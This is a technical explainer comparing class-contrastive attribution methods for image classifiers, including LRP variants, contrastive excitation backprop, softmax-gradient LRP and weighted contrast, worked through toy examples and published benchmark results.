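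Suppose the target's tile contributes 5 to a unit and the two extra neurons contribute 100 and −100, so the unit still receives 5 in total. The z+ rule counts only the positive contributions, 5 and 100, so it sends 95% of the relevance to tiles that cannot affect the output. LRP-0 would pass 100 and −100 back to the same activations, where they cancel. This network is artificial, but it proves that the z+ rule can mark irrelevant pixels. Batch normalisation raises the same issue in ordinary networks, because developers can merge it with a neighbouring layer or treat it as a separate one, and the resulting LRP maps can differ.

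### Does the right tile survive small changes to the image?

An imperceptible change to an image can greatly alter its attribution map, even if the prediction stays the same. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) therefore count only the pixels whose importance they can guarantee. They make a map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image, and label the top K% of pixels in each map "important" and the rest "unimportant". They certify a pixel if it reliably gets the same label in more than 75% of noisy copies. Its label in the combined map then stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, for any change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.10. They leave the other pixels unlabelled.

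Their certified grid score is the number of certified important pixels in the target's tile divided by the number in the whole grid. They tested 12 methods on 5 networks with 100 grids per method. On ResNet-18, the plain gradient had the highest certified grid score at the pixels, but almost none of its pixels were certifiable, so the score is based on only a tiny part of each map. LRP and RISE gave the best combination of localisation and certified pixels, although the comparison on ViT-B/16 did not include LRP.

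The maximum score depends on K. The target's tile makes up 25% of the grid, so if K is 50 and every pixel is certifiable, a perfect map can score only 0.5. At K = 10, the maximum is 1, and LRP, RISE and occlusion came close to it on ResNet-18.

RISE does much better here than in the test by Rao and colleagues, probably because this test counts only the top-scoring pixels. RISE scores a pixel by the model's average output over the random masks that leave it visible, so nearly every pixel gets a positive score. If pixels in the target's tile score 0.6 and all others score 0.5, the ordinary grid score is 0.6 / 2.1 = 0.29, barely above the 0.25 for an even map. But the top 10% of pixels all lie in the target's tile, so the score based on them is 1.

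### Grid scores on vision transformers

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) ran the grid test on four vision transformers. The method it introduces, also called DAVE, starts from the gradient, which in a transformer has two parts. DAVE keeps the part that describes how the network transforms this particular image with the attention weights held fixed, and drops the part that describes how the attention weights and similar quantities would change if the image changed. It then averages the kept part over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image and multiplies the result by the image. This removes much of the grid pattern that the transformer's patches leave in pixel maps.

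The baseline labeled C-LRP in the comparison is Chefer-LRP, a method for transformers by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021). It is different from contrastive LRP, which subtracts the maps of other classes. *Playing the network backward* lists the Chefer method under the name TIBAV. The method weights the attention maps by their gradients for the target class and combines them across layers, so it is class-specific without comparing classes.

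The first four columns of scores come from 500 grids. The last column gives the energy score on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using the boxes around the objects.

| Method | ViT-B, grid | DeiT-B, grid | DeiT-III-B, grid | DINO-B, grid | DINO-B, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
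| LeGrad | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Chefer's method | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DAVE | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

DAVE has the highest grid score on every network, but its lead over AttnLRP on ViT-B is only about 0.02. A score of 0.60 means the target's tile receives about 4.5 times as much positive attribution as the other three tiles do on average.

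The energy score cannot replace the grid test, as LeGrad's results on DINO-B show. LeGrad, which sums gradients with respect to the attention maps, puts 82% of its positive attribution inside the object's box, almost as much as DAVE. On the grid, it scores 0.29, close to the 0.25 of a method that ignores the class. LeGrad can therefore find the object in a photograph, but its maps on this network hardly distinguish one class's object from another's.

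The choice of network can affect the score more than the choice of attribution method. Wróbel and colleagues also tested B-cos transformers, whose design encourages their weights to align with features of the input. The explanations built into these networks scored 0.80 and 0.88 on the grid, and DAVE scored 0.84 and 0.88. Because these networks differ from the others tested, their higher scores may come partly from how they use the image and partly from how easily an attribution method can explain them.

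DAVE does much worse in *Playing the network backward*, which measures the share of attribution inside exact outlines on 565 ImageNet-S photographs. On ViT-B/16, DAVE scores 0.491, compared with 0.615 for Chefer's method and 0.644 for both AttnLRP and LRP with the gamma rule. The paper selected each tunable method's settings on 50 separate images, so poor default settings are unlikely to explain DAVE's lower score.

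Different scoring may partly explain this. Wróbel and colleagues count only positive attribution, while *Playing the network backward* takes absolute values and so counts evidence against the target class as evidence for it. In the cat and dog grid, taking absolute values would lower the correct map's score from 8 / 12 = 0.67 to 8 / 15 = 0.53, because the muzzle's −3 would count as attribution in the wrong place, even though the map is right to show the dog's muzzle as evidence against "cat".

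Tuning improved the adapted alpha-beta rule, which leads that comparison. With α = 2, β = 1 and no further adjustment, the rule scores 0.509. The researchers tried 672 settings and chose the one whose maps best matched the outlines of the 50 selection images, which raised the score on the test images to 0.711. However, the tuned maps were a worse guide to which pixels the model relied on in a perturbation test. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels first, the target logit over the first 20% of removals averaged 7.48 with the tuned maps and 6.97 with the untuned ones (lower is better). AttnLRP reached 6.43.

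## Does subtracting the map of the other classes remove shared evidence?

Subtraction completely removes shared evidence if both maps come from LRP-0 and their values are not rescaled. In the example network, subtracting the dog's map from the cat's leaves 0 for fur, 3 for stripes and −2 for muzzle, which sum to 1, the difference between the two logits. One layer down, subtracting the dog's patch map (−1, 5) from the cat's (7, −2) leaves 8 for the flank and −7 for the head, which also sum to 1.

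The published contrastive methods usually start from the z+ rule instead of LRP-0, because LRP-0 maps of deep networks are noisy. They also give the two maps the same total before subtracting, and set negative scores to zero afterwards. All three choices affect the fur's final score.

### Fur disappears only through clipping

The table treats the three features as the network's inputs. Under the z+ rule, the dog's map is 3.2, 0 and 0.8. Rescaling it to the cat's score of 5 gives 4, 0 and 1.

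| Step | Fur | Stripes | Muzzle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog, rescaled | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat minus dog | −0.67 | 1.67 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Subtraction doesn't cancel the fur, although clipping hides this in the last row, where only the stripes remain. Fur has a weight of 2 for both classes, yet it scored −0.67, as if it counted against "cat". This happens because the z+ rule divides a fixed total, and fur gets a larger share of it for "dog", which has less other evidence. If "dog" is the target instead and the cat's map shrinks to a total of 4, the differences are 0.53, −1.33 and 0.8, and clipping leaves fur with 0.53 points in favour of "dog" over "cat".

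Rescaling can also delete evidence that decides the prediction. In the earlier case where only fur affects the scores and has a slightly larger weight for "cat", the rescaled maps are identical, so their difference is blank.

### Contrastive excitation backpropagation

Zhang and colleagues compare the target class with its opposite. For each output unit, they construct a dual unit with the same last-layer weights multiplied by −1, so "elephant" gets a dual called "non-elephant". They apply the z+ rule to both units, subtract the dual's result from the target's just below the last layer, and pass the difference down in one backward pass. Because the pass is linear, this is equivalent to subtracting two finished maps. They then keep only the positive part of the resulting map.

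Excitation backprop starts with a total of 1 instead of the logit. For "cat", fur gets 0.67 and stripes get 0.33. For "non-cat", the muzzle gets the full 1, because it is the only feature that lowers the cat's logit. Subtracting the second map from the first leaves fur at 0.67, stripes at 0.33 and the muzzle at −1. Fur keeps its full share because a feature cannot count both for and against "cat" at this layer, so nothing can cancel.

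The cancelling happens further down the network, where supporting and opposing features depend on the same pixels. In the small network with two patches, the difference for "cat" is 0.67 on the flank and −0.67 on the head. For "dog", it is −0.6 on the flank and 0.6 on the head. Clipping the negative values leaves only the flank in the cat's map and only the head in the dog's map, whereas the ordinary z+ maps mark both patches for both classes. The method therefore separates the two animals without identifying fur as shared evidence.

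It also doesn't use the dog's weights, so the map for "cat" would be the same whether the user wanted to compare "cat" with "dog" or with "lizard". The muzzle would receive −1 even if it lowered the cat's logit by only 0.01, which is the same distortion that the alpha-beta rule produces.

The construction depends on a rule that treats positive and negative weights differently. Negating every weight leaves the LRP-0 fractions unchanged, so if both units start with the same relevance, their maps are identical and the difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with maps of the gradient's absolute value. The dual's class activation map is the original with its sign flipped, so subtracting it doubles every score and doesn't move the highest point.

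### Large gains when the target is small

Subtracting the map of the other classes clearly improves scores in the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies on the target object. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and the validation images of COCO, a dataset of crowded everyday scenes. Images count as difficult if the target covers less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is present. The scores are percentages of hits, averaged over classes.

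| Dataset and network | Plain, all images | Contrastive, all images | Plain, difficult | Contrastive, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| VOC, GoogLeNet | 79.3 | 85.1 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 39.5 | 49.6 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| COCO, GoogLeNet | 43.6 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5 on VOC, but 42.6 on its difficult images. The contrastive version gains about twelve points on the difficult images and three to six on VOC as a whole, as we would expect if it suppresses other objects.

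Zhang and colleagues computed these maps at an intermediate layer rather than at the pixels, and chose the layer for each network using held-out images. For VGG16 they chose the fourth pooling layer, so the backward pass skipped most of the convolutional layers and the maps had fewer layers in which to become alike.

Subtraction is much more accurate when the two signals have comparable sizes. On the difficult VOC images with GoogLeNet, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 41.6% without the normalisation inside each unit. Normalising only the finished maps before subtracting them raised it to 58.1%.

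The same method does badly at outlining large objects. On the ImageNet validation images, boxes drawn around contrastive maps were wrong 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for plain excitation backprop. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of the object. The method also can't correct for associations the model has learned between objects that appear together. For example, the map for "sink" highlighted the tap, which may accurately reflect the evidence the model used.

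### Two versions of contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues applied the idea to LRP in two ways. Both compute an LRP map for the target class, mainly with the z+ rule. They then subtract a second map that starts with the same total relevance, and set negative pixels to zero.

One version spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes. With only "cat" and "dog", this is the calculation in the table above. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each of the other 999 starts with about a thousandth of that score. The other version negates the target's last-layer weights, as Zhang and colleagues do.

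Gu and colleagues argue that LRP's conservation property makes it unnecessary to normalise the maps, a step that could depend on a single noisy pixel. This is true, but starting both maps from the same score has the same effect as rescaling one to match the other, so the errors with fur remain.

In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) object to the even spread because irrelevant classes can cancel the evidence that matters. For example, the "lizard" class from earlier has a logit of −2, and stripes are the only feature that supports it. The even spread gives "lizard" as much weight as "dog", although the model assigns "lizard" almost no probability.

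Their own method, softmax-gradient LRP, weights the other classes by probability. If p_t is the target's probability and p_n the probability of another class n, the starting relevance is

- p_t(1 − p_t) for the target
- −p_t · p_n for each other class.

These are the slopes of the target's probability with respect to each logit, and they sum to zero. In the three-class network, the probabilities are 0.731 for "cat", 0.269 for "dog" and 0.0007 for "lizard". The table gives the scores for fur, stripes and muzzle when "cat" is the target.

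| Method | Relevance it subtracts | Difference | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive LRP, even spread | 2.5 from "dog", 2.5 from "lizard" | 1.33, −0.83, −0.5 | 1.33, 0, 0 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 5 from "non-cat" | 3.33, 1.67, −5 | 3.33, 1.67, 0 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.196 from "dog", 0.0005 from "lizard" | −0.026, 0.065, −0.039 | 0, 0.065, 0 |

Spreading the subtraction evenly across the other classes wrongly removes the stripes, which distinguish the cat from the dog, and keeps the fur, which both animals have. Softmax-gradient LRP keeps only the stripes because it gives "lizard" almost no weight.

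However, the z+ rule still gives fur −0.026. Differentiating the cat's probability directly and multiplying by the activations would give fur 0.002 and stripes 0.59. Softmax-gradient LRP uses the softmax gradient only for its starting values. It uses the z+ rule in the layers below, so it has that rule's errors.

### A test that guided backpropagation wins

Gu and colleagues found that in photographs of zebras and elephants, LRP marked both animals for either class, while both contrastive versions marked only the animal that matched the class being explained. They then ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

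Always pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well on ImageNet, so the paper uses a harder version of the pointing game. It keeps only the strongest pixels that together make up a chosen percentage of the map's total, and counts a hit if the remaining area lies inside the target's box. Both contrastive versions did much better than LRP at every percentage on AlexNet and VGG16. On VGG16, guided backpropagation beat them when only the very strongest pixels were kept.

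The example shows that the two contrastive versions can identify different features as important. Gu and colleagues take the versions' similar scores on VGG16 as a sign that they are equivalent, but a test on single objects is unlikely to detect the difference.

In the other test, they replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the map's highest point with the average of those pixels across the dataset. They then measured how much the activation of the true class's output neuron fell. The patch covers less than 0.2% of a standard ImageNet input.

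| Method | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, even spread | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrastive versions score highest on AlexNet. On VGG16 they beat LRP by only 0.013 and 0.020, while guided backpropagation beats it by 0.077. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, so its highest point would barely move for a different class. A high score on this test must therefore depend on something other than class sensitivity, probably on finding a sharp, important detail on the only object in the picture.

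Gu and colleagues present the test as a measure of how discriminative the marked pixels are, but it records only the target class's output. In the example, deleting fur lowers the cat's logit the most, so a plain map that ranks fur first would score better than a correct contrastive map. Measuring the cat's logit minus the dog's would reverse the result, since deleting fur doesn't change that difference.

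A smaller experiment in the same paper does test whether the marked pixels matter more to one output than to others. Gu and colleagues took eight neurons in VGG16's first dense layer that were active for a photograph of a toyshop. LRP gave all eight almost the same map, while the version with negated weights marked different toys for most of them, such as a lion for one and a gorilla for another. For each map, the researchers removed the highest-ranked patch and measured the change in all eight neurons. The largest drop often occurred in the neuron whose map was used to choose the patch, though the published matrix of results covers only one photograph.

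### Masking evidence for the second most likely class

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG16 with 50,000 ImageNet images and patches from 1 to 9 pixels wide, and measured the target class's probability. When the target was the true class, softmax-gradient LRP lowered this probability more than LRP and contrastive LRP did at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, lowered it slightly more than softmax-gradient LRP did for patches at least 5 pixels wide.

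Iwana and colleagues recognised that this test might only show whether a method finds the most prominent object, so they repeated it with the second most probable class as the target. Softmax-gradient LRP now had the best result at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM also fell behind contrastive LRP. Masking the highest point of the plain LRP map raised the target's probability. They infer that this point lay on the main object, so masking it removed evidence for the rival class.

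This test gives much better evidence of class sensitivity, because a method that ignores the target would keep masking the main object. It still favours softmax-gradient LRP somewhat, since that method starts from the slope of the same probability that the test measures. The second most probable class is also often another label for the same animal, such as a similar breed, rather than a second object in the picture.

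In a thresholded pointing game, softmax-gradient LRP was the best of the LRP methods at every threshold. It was more accurate than Guided Grad-CAM when the test kept more than 67% of the positive pixels, but less accurate below that.

Iwana and colleagues also show that their method does poorly when the target fills the whole image, or when it is so minor that the other classes overwhelm it, as with some chocolate sauce on a plate of food. In one of their successful examples, a picture of a spider's web, the method removes the spider from the map for "spider web". If the model uses the spider to recognise the web, the spider is shared evidence, and its absence from the map doesn't mean that the model ignored it.

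### An outside comparison

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021) compared contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP with their own method on VGG-19 in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*. They agreed that both methods separate two objects in one image, but found that the maps strongly favour edges and don't clearly divide the object from its background.

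In their perturbation test, they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. With the true class as the target, LRP scored 26.8, contrastive LRP 31.6 and softmax-gradient LRP 32.4. Relative attributing propagation (RAP), which Gur and colleagues describe as class-agnostic, scored 38.7. As in the patch test, a method can score highest without responding to the target class.

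On ImageNet photographs with exact outlines, contrastive LRP classified 53.3% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 74.9% for LRP. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gur and colleagues thresholded the LRP map at its mean and the contrastive map at zero. Still, the result agrees with the box test by Zhang and colleagues. Although subtraction helps a map distinguish between objects, it makes the map worse at covering a single object.

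### What is left when the two maps are almost equal?

Sixt and colleagues argue that subtracting two collapsed maps does not restore what the lower layers removed. They scaled the two identical-looking VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to the range 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The absolute differences came to 0.000371. They say contrastive LRP gives results similar to this difference map.

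Stretching the scores to the full colour range would make such a small difference look as strong as any other map. But a small difference can still be correct. In the earlier chain of layers with two units, subtracting the dog's map from the cat's after three layers gives (0.008, −0.008), which has the right sign for both units.

With more than two classes, the differences can converge as well. Suppose each layer has three units and its matrix has the rows (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.3, 0.7). "Cat" starts at the first unit, "dog" at the second and "lizard" at the third. After three layers, the differences are

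- cat minus dog: 0.172, −0.001, −0.171
- dog minus lizard: 0.171, 0.001, −0.172.

The two maps are almost the same, although they compare different pairs of classes. Subtraction has removed the pattern that all three maps share and left the next most persistent one, which also depends more on the layers than on the classes. In a convolutional network, the most persistent differences are probably those between distant regions, because the collapse is slower between positions. That would explain how contrastive maps can distinguish the zebra from the elephants but show little about which of the zebra's features mattered.

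Rounding is another limit. After ten layers of the two-unit chain, the maps differ by about 0.0000001, close to the smallest step that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent near 0.5. Subtracting at the top and sending down the difference, as Zhang and colleagues do, largely avoids this loss of precision but does not stop the differences from converging. Sixt and colleagues accept that this method increases class sensitivity, but expect its maps to become insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

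### Similar classes still get similar maps

Gu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that explanations for similar classes remain similar, and leave finer distinctions to future work. For the version with the even spread, this follows from the arithmetic. Write F_t for the z+ map of class t when it starts with a relevance of 1, F̄ for the average of these maps over all N classes, and s for the target's score. Before clipping, the contrastive map is

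s · N/(N − 1) · (F_t − F̄).

The method subtracts the map of the average class. If "Persian cat" and "tiger cat" have equal scores, it subtracts the same average from both maps, and the difference between them grows only by a factor of N/(N − 1), which is 1.001 for ImageNet. Subtraction makes this difference easier to see by removing the background common to all classes. Fur that isn't evidence for most ImageNet classes stays bright in both cats' maps.

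Softmax-gradient LRP handles this case better, because most of what it subtracts comes from the map of a close rival with a high probability. Iwana and colleagues judged this advantage by eye, on a photograph of water ouzels, one of about 60 kinds of bird in ImageNet.

### Relative sectional propagation

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, Nam, Choi and Lee (2020) criticize contrastive maps for assigning positive or negative scores to backgrounds, corners and watermarks. Their method uses gradients to compare classes at the last convolutional layer, then tries to preserve that comparison as it propagates scores back through the earlier layers.

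The method multiplies the feature maps by their average gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but keeps the features separate. It does this for the target and for each rival class that the model also predicts, scales each result to a maximum of 1, and subtracts the rivals from the target. In a step called purging, it then adds up the scores of all the features at each position and deletes any feature whose sign disagrees with the total. It propagates the positive and negative parts separately, shifts scores near zero into the negative range, and purges again at every layer.

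Purging stops opposite scores at one position from cancelling, which keeps the regions distinct, but it also discards evidence. If a position has 3 points from stripes and −2 from a muzzle, the total is 1 and the muzzle's contribution disappears. The resulting map can show where the cat is, but it no longer shows how the features add up to the cat's lead.

Nam and colleagues ran the pointing game, tracing every method except Grad-CAM back to the first convolutional layer. The table gives the share of hits on VOC 2007 for all labelled classes, with the share for difficult images after the slash. The contrastive variant compares the target with all other classes and uses contrastive excitation backprop for the starting map.

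| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 0.735 / 0.520 | 0.785 / 0.623 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 0.766 / 0.634 | 0.857 / 0.741 |
| Relative sectional propagation | 0.849 / 0.712 | 0.859 / 0.749 |
| Relative sectional propagation, contrastive variant | 0.785 / 0.627 | 0.891 / 0.777 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.866 / 0.740 | 0.903 / 0.823 |

Relative sectional propagation clearly beats contrastive excitation backprop on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 only the contrastive variant gains more than a point. Grad-CAM has the highest score in every column. Since relative sectional propagation starts from something close to a Grad-CAM map, its achievement is to preserve most of that map's class information at a finer scale.

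Subtraction also works less well when classes share evidence on a single object. Nam and colleagues report that ResNet-50 sometimes assigns two classes to one object based on different features, and the maps for the two classes then overlap. In those cases, comparing the target class with all other classes worked better than comparing it only with the other predicted classes.

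## Do contrastive maps mark the pixels that decide between two classes?

Contrastive maps built from gradients avoid the z+ rule's errors with fur, but the user still has to decide how much of each rival class's map to subtract. Wang and Wang (2022) showed in *Why Not Other Classes?* that softmax can set these amounts. For many methods, explaining the target's softmax probability instead of its logit is the same as subtracting the maps of all the other classes from the target's, each weighted by its class's share of the remaining probability.

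### Where the weights come from

Write y_k for the logit of class k and p_t for the probability of the target class t. The slopes of p_t with respect to the logits are the starting values of softmax-gradient LRP, p_t(1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t · p_s for any other class s. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the pixels is

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)∇y_t − Σ_s p_t p_s ∇y_s = p_t(1 − p_t) · (∇y_t − Σ_s α_s ∇y_s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t),

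where the sums over s run over every class except the target. The weights α_s add up to 1. Wang and Wang call the expression in the last bracket the weighted contrast.

The factor in front of the bracket is the same positive number for every pixel, so it changes the map's brightness but not its pattern. When the model is almost certain, the factor is close to zero, and a computer may round every value in the map to zero. Explaining the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), avoids this problem because its gradient is the bracket without the factor.

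### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Two older schemes weight the subtracted maps differently. Mean contrast gives all the other classes equal weight, as contrastive LRP does when it spreads the score evenly. Max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class. With two classes, all three schemes give the same map.

They differ if the example network has a third class, "car", whose feature weights are all zero, so that its logit is 0. The probabilities are then 0.727 for "cat", 0.268 for "dog" and 0.005 for "car". "Dog" has 98.2% of the probability not assigned to "cat", so its weight in the contrast is 0.982, and the weight of "car" is 0.018.

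| Map for "cat" | What it subtracts | Fur | Stripes | Muzzle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Mean contrast | Half of dog, half of car | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Max contrast | Dog | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.982 of dog, 0.018 of car | 0.07 | 2.98 | −1.98 | 1.07 |

Mean contrast leaves fur with 2 points because it weights the car as heavily as the dog, even though the model assigns the car a very low probability. Weighted contrast leaves fur with 0.07 points because fur does help to rule out the car, but there was only a small chance that the picture showed one.

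The error of mean contrast grows with the number of classes. If the network had 1,000 classes and 998 of them had zero weights like "car", the dog's map would have a weight of only 1/999 in the average that mean contrast subtracts, and fur would keep 3.996 of its 4 points. The other classes in a real network have positive and negative weights, but these largely cancel in the average. Wang and Wang found that mean contrast gave almost the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. Mean contrast removes evidence that nearly every class shares, but in a varied dataset the evidence that two similar classes share is seldom that widespread.

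All three schemes pass a check that the ordinary map fails. If we raise the weight of fur by 10 for every class, each logit rises by 20 and the probabilities stay the same. The three contrastive maps also stay the same, but the ordinary map for "cat" now gives fur 24 points instead of 4.

Max contrast has a different weakness: it ignores every class below the runner-up. It also makes the maps of the top two classes exact opposites. Wang and Wang give the example of a bird whose head supports both the most likely species, groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, shiny cowbird. The weighted map indicates that the head counts more towards the cowbird, but the max map does not show this. If two rival classes have nearly equal logits, a tiny change to the image can also swap their order and abruptly change the max map, while the weighted map would change smoothly.

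### Most contrasts look the same

A user may want to compare the prediction with one particular class instead of all of them. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, built a version of Grad-CAM for questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?". They take the loss that would train the network to answer Q and send its gradient back to the last convolutional layer. For the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_Q, this gradient is

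(1 − p_Q) · (Σ_s α_s ∇y_s − ∇y_Q),

which is the weighted contrast for Q with its sign reversed and a constant in front. When the model is confident in P, nearly all the weight falls on P, and the result is close to the gradient of y_P − y_Q.

Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 contrasts for an ImageNet photograph that the network labelled "bull mastiff". Most of them marked the dog's face, whether the contrast class was "golf ball" or "minibus". These classes share little evidence with a dog, so subtracting their maps removes little from the dog's map. The contrast with "boxer", a similar breed, marked the snout. In other photographs, the method marked a spoonbill's neck when the contrast class was "flamingo", and a car's roof when the choice was between a convertible and a coupe. These regions look sensible, but the researchers did not test whether they affected the network's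 choice.

### Which methods does the proof cover?

The proof assumes that the map is a linear function of the gradients at the output, so that a weighted sum of logits gives the same weighted sum of maps. The plain gradient and gradient times input meet this condition, as does LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases, where it equals gradient times input. Linear approximation, which multiplies each activation in a convolutional layer by its own gradient, also meets it.

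Subtracting one class's Grad-CAM map from another's gives the map for the difference between their scores only if Grad-CAM's final ReLU is removed, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Wang and Wang therefore remove it and treat the negative areas as evidence for other classes. Subtraction doesn't work this way for guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU in the network.

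Wang and Wang also include Integrated Gradients, reasoning that it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases if the reference is a blank image. That is true for logits but not for probabilities, because softmax's slopes change along the path from the blank image to the real one. In the three-class example, all the logits start at 0, so "dog" and "car" begin with equal weights, and the dog's weight rises gradually to 0.982. Integrated Gradients on the cat's probability gives fur 0.16, stripes 0.66 and muzzle −0.42. Fur scores about a quarter as much as stripes, compared with about a fortieth under weighted contrast.

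Classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used library, usually leave out the softmax step, so a tool that explains "the output" normally explains the logit rather than the softmax probability. Wang and Wang found this mismatch in two popular attribution packages. In a two-class model with a single output, however, that output is already the difference between the two classes' scores, so even an ordinary map of it is contrastive.

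### Nudging every pixel

In their first experiment, Wang and Wang repeatedly changed each image by raising every pixel with a positive score in the map by a small fixed amount and lowering every pixel with a negative score by the same amount. They took 1, 2 or 10 steps, keeping the total size of the steps the same, and recorded how the correct class's logit, its probability and the model's accuracy changed. They tested nine convolutional networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy more than the ordinary gradient, mean contrast or max contrast did.

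In the *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the test on nine networks and found the same pattern. Weighted and max contrast raised the probability and accuracy, while the ordinary gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. The last two should give similar results, because mean contrast hardly differs from the ordinary gradient when there are 1,000 classes.

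To repeat the experiment, the Swedish team had to work out some details of the method. The original paper gives the largest allowed change per pixel, ε, as 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Wang and Wang told the team that they had used 0.003. The equation that limits each pixel was also wrong. It allows values between min(x − ε, 0) and max(x + ε, 1), so a grey pixel of 0.5 could take any value from 0 to 1. The correct limits are max(x − ε, 0) and min(x + ε, 1), which keep that pixel between 0.497 and 0.503. The mistake would have had little effect on the results, because the steps change each pixel by at most ε in total, but it made the description hard to follow.

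A more basic problem is that the weighted map was almost certain to win. Eriksson and colleagues object that all of the paper's results are measured by the class's probability, so a method that starts from the probability should beat the same method started from the logit. For a single small step, this follows from calculus. If every pixel may change by the same amount, the sign of a function's gradient gives the direction that raises the function fastest. Weighted contrast has the same sign as the gradient of the probability, while the ordinary map has the same sign as the gradient of the logit.

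The test also ignores the size of the scores. In the three-class example, the ordinary, mean and weighted maps all give fur and stripes positive scores and muzzle a negative one. The test would therefore change the features in the same way for all three maps, although fur scores 4 in one and 0.07 in another.

### Keeping only the evidence for one bird

Another experiment blurs large regions of the image. In one photograph, a classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. Wang and Wang blurred every region that ordinary Grad-CAM scored as negative for "albatross". This should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they instead blurred the negative regions of the weighted map, the probability rose from 0.221 to 0.835.

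Wang and Wang repeated this on five datasets of similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. According to *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), attribution maps still have trouble explaining decisions between such classes. Wang and Wang trained VGG-16 further on each dataset and used only images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They then kept either the positive or the negative regions of a map and blurred the rest or filled it with zeros or average colours.

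The score is the relative probability of the top two classes. For the runner-up, this is exp(y_2) / (exp(y_1) + exp(y_2)), averaged over the images. It should rise when only the runner-up's positive regions remain and fall when only its negative regions remain. The table shows the runner-up's results with Grad-CAM and blurring.

| Dataset | Original image | Positive kept, ordinary | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, ordinary | Negative kept, weighted |
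|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Birds, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The ordinary bird maps carry almost no information about which of the two species a region favours. In the original study, the runner-up species scored slightly higher when only its negative regions remained than when only its positive regions did. Both scores lie between the starting value and 0.5, as we would expect if blurring only made the two species harder to tell apart. With the weighted map, one of these tests raises the score well above 0.5 and the other lowers it below its starting value, and blurring alone cannot explain both.

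Eriksson and colleagues changed the same number of pixels for both maps, so the size of the blurred area cannot explain the gap either. They got similar results with linear approximation and with XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each gradient by the activation at the same position.

The objection about probability also applies here, but less strongly. When two classes dominate, weighted contrast is close to the gradient of the difference between their logits, and the relative probability depends only on that difference. But the gradient describes tiny changes at one layer, while this test removes whole regions of the picture, so the weighted map's success was not guaranteed. The experiment is good evidence that the map marks regions that help decide between two close candidates. It is weaker evidence that weighted contrast is a better method than Grad-CAM, whose ordinary maps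 have a different purpose.

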